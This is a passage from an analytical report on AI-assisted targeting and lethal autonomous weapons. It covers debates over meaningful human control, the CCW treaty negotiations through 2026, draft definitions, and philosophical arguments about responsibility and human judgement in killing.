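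He also objects that the phrase sets no minimum quality for the human's involvement, encourages officials to ignore what people did earlier in the process, and poorly describes how people and machines work together. He cites a warning from Crootof and two colleagues about policymakers who "slap a human in" a process and consider the matter settled.

Naming the exact action, such as the release of a bomb, would answer the first objection. The lack of a standard of quality is a bigger problem, because an officer who spends twenty seconds confirming that a target is male is in the loop just as much as one who spends an hour comparing photographs.

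DiNapoli would judge the use of AI in targeting by whether it is under meaningful human control, which people could establish at several stages from development to use. He thinks the Pentagon already does much of this, but in a disjointed way. His standard would also cover the software that develops targets, which the directive probably doesn't cover. However, "meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate", so the proposal depends on his baseline test for it. Officials could also simply label a process "meaningful".

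### Putting the judgement into design

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, goes further in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. He argues that a late human override is the least reliable safeguard in the cases where people most want one. In battle, the operator is short of time and under stress, and often knows nothing that the system doesn't.

His example is a report that links a threat to a white van. Soldiers then have to decide which white vans to attack, using weak clues such as timing and movement. Whatever rule they follow, they will miss some dangerous vans or hit some harmless ones, and reducing one error increases the other.

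Suppose that 1,000 white vans pass through an area and 10 carry explosives. Under a loose rule, the system stops 9 of the 10 but also attacks 5 percent of the harmless vans, about 50. Under a strict rule, it stops 6 and attacks 0.5 percent of the harmless vans, about 5. The loose rule therefore stops three more bombs but hits about 45 more harmless vans. Santoro thinks commanders, lawyers and political leaders should choose between such rules in advance, because a frightened sergeant will choose differently from a calm one. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong instead of second-guessing individual shots.

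The case of the Patriot battery in Kuwait supports his view, since tighter criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile would have protected the Tornado better than a more alert crew. The case of Lavender supports it in part, since lowering the system's threshold was a design choice with larger effects than most individual reviews. But officers changed that threshold during the war to get more targets. Moving judgement into design protects people only if someone can stop commanders from changing the design when it becomes inconvenient.

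It also gives suppliers more influence. If a company trains the model that weighs the clues about the van, its engineers help decide which errors the model makes, regardless of the contract's terms on lawful use. The Pentagon could set the threshold itself, but it would need tests that could reveal the choices already built into the model.

### What designers cannot foresee

The main objection to Santoro's argument is that designers can't know what situation a commander will face. The Department of Defense lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of weapon failure. Santoro replies that unfamiliar situations are just as hard for people. If a situation is too strange for a model trained on extensive data, he sees no reason to expect a single exhausted operator to do better.

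This reply works when the operator has the same data as the machine and must decide at once. It is much weaker when the operator has other information. Suppose the white vans gather at one house for a wedding. A program trained on vehicle movements might score them as a convoy, while a soldier close enough to hear the music would recognise a wedding without any special training. People can also recognise that an order no longer serves its purpose, and they can often wait.

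Designers can also design a weapon to wait, and the directive requires a weapon to stop or request help if it can't complete an attack within its limits. The wedding would not trigger that rule, because the vans match the description and are in the right area at the right time. Even if designers are sure that surprises will come, they may not be able to write a rule to detect them.

Monitoring the system as a whole would not prevent the first strike on a wedding party either. Suppose a weapon normally hits the wrong target in 2 percent of attacks, and a change in enemy tactics raises this to 6 percent. If monitors raise an alarm at the third wrong strike in fifty, they will miss the change about four times in ten, and they will raise a false alarm in about 8 percent of fifty-attack periods when nothing has changed. These figures assume that somebody promptly finds out which strikes were wrong,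 which can take months in war.

Santoro rejects final approval only as the primary safeguard, and only when operators are under extreme pressure and know no more than the system does. Many strikes don't meet those conditions. For example, staff planning to hit a fixed building next week have time to set the threshold carefully and then send someone to look at the building.

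## The Geneva talks and the case for and against a ban

The Pentagon can rewrite its rule on autonomous weapons at any time, and the rule does not apply to Russia or China. A treaty could set limits for many countries. Governments have discussed one in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement that lets members add protocols on particular kinds of weapon. In 1995 they added a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people, before armies had used such lasers widely.

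Members first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in November 2013. On 21 November 2026, they gave a group of experts two more years to draft rules, and put off deciding whether the rules will be legally binding.

### From talks to a draft

The CCW has 128 members and works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. The yearly meetings began informally and became a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). In 2023 members told the group to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording let opponents of a treaty help draft its contents without conceding that there should be one.

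The chairman, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft in 2024 and kept revising it during the talks. By September 2025, 42 states were ready to start negotiating (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but In den Bosch told reporters in March that states would realistically miss that deadline, according to ThePrint.

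The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch called it "a monumental result". Austria said that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

Governments then argued about what to do with the report. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a Peruvian plan for fifteen days of negotiations a year in 2027 and 2028, ending in a draft protocol. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to finish within a year. On 29 October, 163 countries in a UN General Assembly committee voted for negotiations on "an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus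 and North Korea voted against, and nine countries abstained.

The vote could not override the CCW's consensus rule. According to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), the November conference ran through its last night until just before five in the morning, ending after Russian objections. Members agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both American and Russian opposition, and says states will choose between a binding protocol and a voluntary framework once the drafting is done.

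Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The campaign Stop Killer Robots had said beforehand that a mandate without a specified outcome would be a waste of resources. That judgment is too harsh if the experts produce precise wording, because other negotiators could use it. But every state that opposed a treaty in 2026 will still have a veto in 2028.

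Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, calls for this in its statement *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026). Governments that had given up on the CCW negotiated treaties against landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 without needing everyone's consent. The United States, Russia and China joined neither, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states began leaving the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could stop companies in its member states from making them, but it would not stop Russia from using drones that already search for their own targets.

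### What the draft would forbid and allow

The September report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that kills, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Just before the group adopted the definition, In den Bosch read out his understanding of it, according to a United Nations transcript. On his reading, the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its makers designed it for. It does not cover a system if the people planning the attack have picked the target themselves, or a particular group such as one formation of tanks. It does apply if they name only a category, such as any tank, and the system finds one.

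The American directive makes nearly the same distinction between drones that finish an attack on a marked target and drones that search for their own targets. A ship's automatic gun would probably meet the definition, because it can shoot down an aircraft with people aboard.

Software that recommends targets falls outside the definition as long as a person approves each strike. A treaty using this definition would therefore not have covered Lavender, or Maven's part in the strike on the Minab school. The boundary is less clear when such software passes its output to an autonomous weapon. Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the definition covers components merely "operating together", where earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. A sensor network or analysis program might then count as part of a weapon in one attack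 and not in the next, and governments might have to review its legality as if it were a weapon.

The table's other wording comes from the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December 2025 draft. The September report kept the same broad structure but changed some of the language.

| Wording in the December draft | Example it would rule out | Example it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
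| No use if effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" | A swarm whose choice of targets nobody can predict | A well-tested drone searching an evacuated stretch of the front for tanks |
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Launching a weapon when nobody has assessed whether the attack is lawful | Automatic missile defence that a crew switches on when it expects an attack |
| Limits on "types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements" | A drone that attacks whatever it finds until its fuel runs out | A drone confined to one road, one hour and two tanks |
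| No significant change to the mission "by the system without human intervention" | A drone that learns in flight to attack vans as well as tanks | A software update that engineers install between flights |
| Systems that people can stop in time, or that disable themselves | A jammed drone that keeps hunting indefinitely | A jammed drone that destroys itself after an hour |

Only the first row is an outright prohibition, and the draft presents it as already required by the law of war. The last three rows come from a list of measures that states "should" take. A government could sign the text, ignore one of those measures and argue that it had broken no rule.

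During the last week of talks, the chairman's revision left out the limit on the number of engagements. Norway, Nigeria and the Red Cross asked for it back. Without a limit, an officer's single authorisation to launch a drone carrying twenty small bombs could cover twenty separate attacks.

The Red Cross also wanted to confine autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. A house or a school becomes a lawful target only because of how someone is using it, which may change without any visible sign. Software can classify a tank mostly by recognising it, but to classify a building it would also need current information about whether soldiers are still there.

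### The order of the words

Delegates spent much of that week on whether to write "human judgment and control" or "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another transcript, records their reasons. Israel said that people could easily read the first version as a demand for continuous human control over the weapon. Pakistan objected that the second version doesn't specify that the control must be human, so a machine could be said to control itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) also wanted "human" to apply to both judgment and control.

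A more practical dispute was over how long human control must last. Ireland proposed that people remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that a person cannot do this in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Israel wanted to drop a requirement that people determine from an attack's expected effects that it will be lawful, arguing that designers and planners could build in the necessary limits beforehand.

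Norway answered that a decision before launch is sometimes enough but not always, since the law requires people to reassess an attack when circumstances change. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a road for tanks for an hour, and after ten minutes a column of refugees turns onto the road. Under Israel's wording, the commander may have done enough by checking the road beforehand, while Norway's requires either a way to intervene during the flight, such as a radio link, or a flight short enough that such a change is unlikely. Pakistan pointed out that a careful commander may still be unable to stop the weapon.

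The September report uses "control and human judgment", the word order that Israel, Britain and Japan supported. Turkey accepted the phrase on the understanding that it creates no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require constant control. Other delegations read more into it, so the consensus was partly about wording rather than meaning.

### Where governments stand

Few governments want to ban every autonomous weapon. Most supporters of a treaty would prohibit some and restrict the rest.

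| Party | On new law | On human control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Prefers voluntary norms | People can exercise it indirectly, including through measures taken before use |
| Russia | Sees no convincing case for new restrictions | Important, but each state should choose its form |
| China | Supports developing rules, through a mandate acceptable to all | Its 2022 proposal would ban only a narrow class of weapons |
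| The seven-country group | Wants a binding protocol quickly | A binding requirement |
| Red Cross | Wants binding rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people | People must control a weapon's effects in each attack |
| Britain | Wants the work to continue within the CCW | Judgement matters most, and many measures can give effect to it |

China's position is further from that of the treaty's supporters than it sounds. Its 2022 proposal described unacceptable weapons as lethal, wholly free of human involvement, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve beyond what people expect. A weapon had to have all five features to count as unacceptable. Since no army has much use for a weapon it can't stop, China could support a ban on such weapons without giving up anything it is likely to build.

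The seven countries have wide support, though how much depends on what states are asked. JURIST cites a Stop Killer Robots count of 98 states that back a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. This is far fewer than the 163 that voted in October, probably because the resolution did not say whether the instrument should be binding.

Britain's plans at home help explain its caution. In its defence review of June 2025, the government promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems and a "digital targeting web" by 2027, which would connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons so that forces can strike faster. Britain also opposes weapons that lack meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement across their life cycle. In Geneva, it warned against focusing too narrowly on responsibility at a single point in that cycle. That position suits a web in which a satellite, an analyst,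 a program and a gun crew all contribute to one attack. But it also makes it easier for everyone involved to assume that somebody else exercised the judgement.

### Who is responsible for a machine's crime

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument against autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined a machine that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. He argued that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for such deaths, and he rejected three candidates. The programmers may have warned that the machine could choose wrongly, and a machine that learns and decides for itself is no longer carrying out their choices. The commander ordered the mission but could not control what the machine decided. Punishing the machine is pointless because it cannot suffer. Since nobody can fairly be blamed, Sparrow concluded that using the weapon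 is unethical.

Artillery officers can't control exactly where every shell lands either, yet armies hold them responsible for firing. Sparrow answered that a shell goes astray by chance, whereas the machine he imagined acts for reasons of its own. His argument therefore doesn't cover the drones in Ukraine, which have no reasons in this sense. When a commander sends a drone that mistakes tractors for tanks one time in ten, he knowingly takes a risk, and others can judge whether he should have.

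Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller developed this reply in 2016. Engineers build bridges to an agreed tolerance for failure, and regulators are responsible for setting it. Armed forces could likewise set a tolerable error rate for a weapon and hold people responsible for choosing it, testing it and staying within it. This works only if somebody has measured the error rate in conditions like those of the attack. Otherwise, a commander can honestly say that the failure was unforeseeable, and the responsibility gap returns because of poor testing.

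The December draft states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", but that sentence does not identify who is responsible. The draft's requirement that states have ways of investigating incidents would help more. Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026), in *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, found that the September report places few direct obligations on the companies that develop autonomous weapons, though their engineers may be the only people who could have foreseen a fault.

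### Killing as a human decision

In 2012, the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro argued that people have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has determined that doing so is legitimate "in each and every case". He compared the decision to a trial, where the court owes the accused a judge who considers the evidence and could decide otherwise, even if a program would reach the right verdict more often. On this argument, a killing that no person has considered is arbitrary in the same way as a verdict without a judge, whether or not someone can be blamed for it afterwards.

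One objection to Asaro's argument is that soldiers often kill without considering each death separately. An artillery crew that shells a trench does not know who is in it. Asaro's supporters can answer that someone has at least judged that this particular trench is a lawful target at that moment, whereas the commander of a searching drone has approved a description and left the machine to find people who match it. Human Rights Watch calls treating people as data in this way "digital dehumanization" and wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

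Those at risk may care more about the number of mistakes. If a machine would wrongly kill two villagers where soldiers would kill ten, insisting on human decisions would mean eight more deaths. Asaro's argument has to hold even in that case, and many people who find it attractive would probably hesitate. It also needs a standard for what counts as a decision, because the officers who checked only that Lavender's targets were male still formally made a decision in each case.

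The legal test of proportionality raises a narrower, more practical problem because it weighs civilian harm against military advantage, which have no common unit. Suppose a drone is permitted to attack fuel lorries if it detects no more than two civilians nearby. At noon the fuel is on its way to an offensive that might break through the front. By evening the offensive has collapsed, and destroying a lorry would achieve almost nothing. The drone's sensors would still detect a lorry and two bystanders, but the attack may now be unlawful.

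A commander can reduce this problem by keeping the mission short and setting a strict limit on civilian harm, perhaps allowing none. This rules out some lawful attacks, which an army may find acceptable. But commanders can also easily raise a preset limit, as Israeli commanders reportedly did in Gaza, and the software would apply whatever limit they set.

### Machines without fear

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued from 2009 onwards that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He reasoned that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until a target is identified, and that it feels no anger when a comrade dies. He also argued that robots could avoid scenario fulfillment, the bias that Navy medical staff suspected aboard the Vincennes.

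Arkin cited a US Army survey of soldiers and marines in the Iraq war, about one in ten of whom admitted mistreating civilians. As a remedy, he designed an "ethical governor", a program between the targeting software and the weapon that blocks an attack unless the rules of engagement call for it and no legal constraint forbids it. He favoured a moratorium over a ban, so that research could establish whether such machines would do better than human troops.

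The comparison with frightened soldiers is fair for infantry but less so for many of the people autonomous weapons would replace. A drone pilot in a shelter or an analyst planning next week's strikes faces little danger and can also wait. For the governor to apply a rule against shooting people who surrender, the software must recognise surrender, even by a man who still has a rifle on his back.

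Obedience is useful only when the orders are lawful. A soldier told to fire on a crowd may refuse, or deliberately miss. Arkin wanted machines that would refuse unlawful orders too, but the army that owns a machine writes its constraints and can remove them. His proposal therefore offers most to armies that already want to obey the law. Fewer mistakes by those armies would save lives, which is a reason to permit some research and demand good tests, but a weak reason to leave other armies unregulated.

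### Whether existing law is enough

In 2013 Michael Schmitt, a former US military lawyer, responded to calls for a ban by arguing that critics confused whether a weapon is unlawful in itself with whether a particular use of it is unlawful. A weapon is unlawful in itself if, for example, nobody could direct it at a military target in any circumstances. A drone that cannot distinguish a tank from a bus may be legal against a tank column in an empty desert and illegal in a town. Commanders who use it in the town already break the law, so a ban would mainly prevent the lawful use in the desert. Schmitt also thought it was too early to ban a technology whose development nobody could foresee.

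That last point is weaker now that armies use such weapons. His main point is still hard to answer, and Russia, Israel and Turkey rely on versions of it. Panama replied in the talks that ten years of discussion about human control had clarified existing rules in light of new technology. The law Schmitt relies on requires a commander to take feasible precautions, but it doesn't specify whether an hour or a week is too long to leave a drone searching, so states can set different limits and all claim to comply.

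Governments have also banned particular weapons that general law already restricted. An officer could in theory lay landmines lawfully, by marking the field and removing the mines later. Many states gave up that option because armies so often failed to take these steps. The same reasoning gives more support to a ban on autonomous weapons that target people than to a ban on all autonomous weapons. Software has the most trouble when the target is a person, who may be surrendering, wounded or a civilian, whereas guns that shoot down missiles have a long record of use with few accidents. An army also loses little by having a person choose whom to attack, unless, as some argue, the faster side wins.

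### Two conditions for meaningful control

The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and diplomats have disputed its meaning ever since. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers in the Netherlands, proposed a definition that does not mention a loop. It has two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system's behaviour changes in response to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them. Tracing means that one can follow an action back to at least one person who designed or used the system, understood what it could do, and recognised their own responsibility for it.

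A commander who wants to stop enemy tanks from reaching a bridge might send a drone to search the approach road for an hour. If the drone finds a tank with a family sheltering beside it, she has reason to spare the family as well as to save the bridge.

| Version of the strike | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| The drone ignores people near the tank, as the commander knows | Fails | Holds |
| The drone breaks off if it sees people, but nobody told the commander what it can and cannot recognise | Holds here | Fails, unless a designer both understood this use and accepted responsibility for it |
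| The drone breaks off, and the commander knows from tests how often it overlooks people and has accepted that risk | Holds | Holds |
| An officer approves each shot in seconds, without knowing what the software looks for | Fails if the officer misses the family | Probably fails |

In the third version, the drone meets both conditions even though no one approves the shot. In the last, a human is in the loop, but there may be no meaningful control. The conditions also apply to people and machines together. If the commander uses the simpler drone only after scouts confirm that civilians have left, the whole operation may respond to her reasons even though the drone alone does not.

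Tracking is a matter of degree, because no weapon responds to every reason that might matter. The drone that spares the family may not detect a crew waving a white shirt. The definition does not specify which reasons a weapon must respond to before an army may use it, so somebody has to decide. Testers can still apply the definition by adding a family, a white shirt or an ambulance to an exercise and seeing whether the attack stops. This is more informative than asking whether a person pressed a button.

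### Blame for the nearest person

A commander can satisfy the tracing condition while the operator beside the machine understands very little. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes what may happen to that operator. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Sparrow feared that nobody would be responsible, whereas Elish worries that an inquiry will hold the wrong person responsible.

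Civilian experience gives some support. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her properly, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking for whenever the computer was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The example is imperfect, because the driver had been looking away from the road and might have braked in time. But Uber had made her its last safeguard, in the kind of monitoring job that Bainbridge warned about.

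The armed forces held nobody to account after the Vincennes and Patriot shoot-downs, but they may be less forgiving towards a reviewer who approves a program's recommendation that leads to a massacre. If she had twenty seconds to review a file that the program had filled, a rule requiring "human control" would have made her the person to blame without giving her a way to prevent the attack. The December draft recommends understandable controls and training, which would help. An inquiry should also ask what the reviewer could have seen, how long she had and whether she could realistically have refused, then put the same questions to whoever set those conditions.

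### What the public thinks

An Ipsos poll in 28 countries, published in 2021, found that 61 percent of respondents opposed lethal autonomous weapons and 21 percent supported them. Asaro's argument seems to be more popular than Sparrow's among the opponents. Two thirds of them said that such weapons cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and about half said that the weapons would be unaccountable.

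Løvold reports a 2026 survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for an international treaty to control the use of AI weapons. In the survey, 94 percent of British respondents supported such a treaty, and results in France and Germany were similar. Even some opponents of a ban could accept "control", so the survey is better evidence that people want some rules than that they want any particular ones.

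Distrust of the technology doesn't fully explain the opposition, since people can think a machine is accurate and still not want it to decide whom to kill. In Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country survey, the respondents whom researchers later compared with the West Point cadets leaned towards thinking that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans.

In an American survey experiment published in 2016, Horowitz found that opposition to autonomous weapons fell when respondents read that the weapons would protect US troops or that other countries were developing them.
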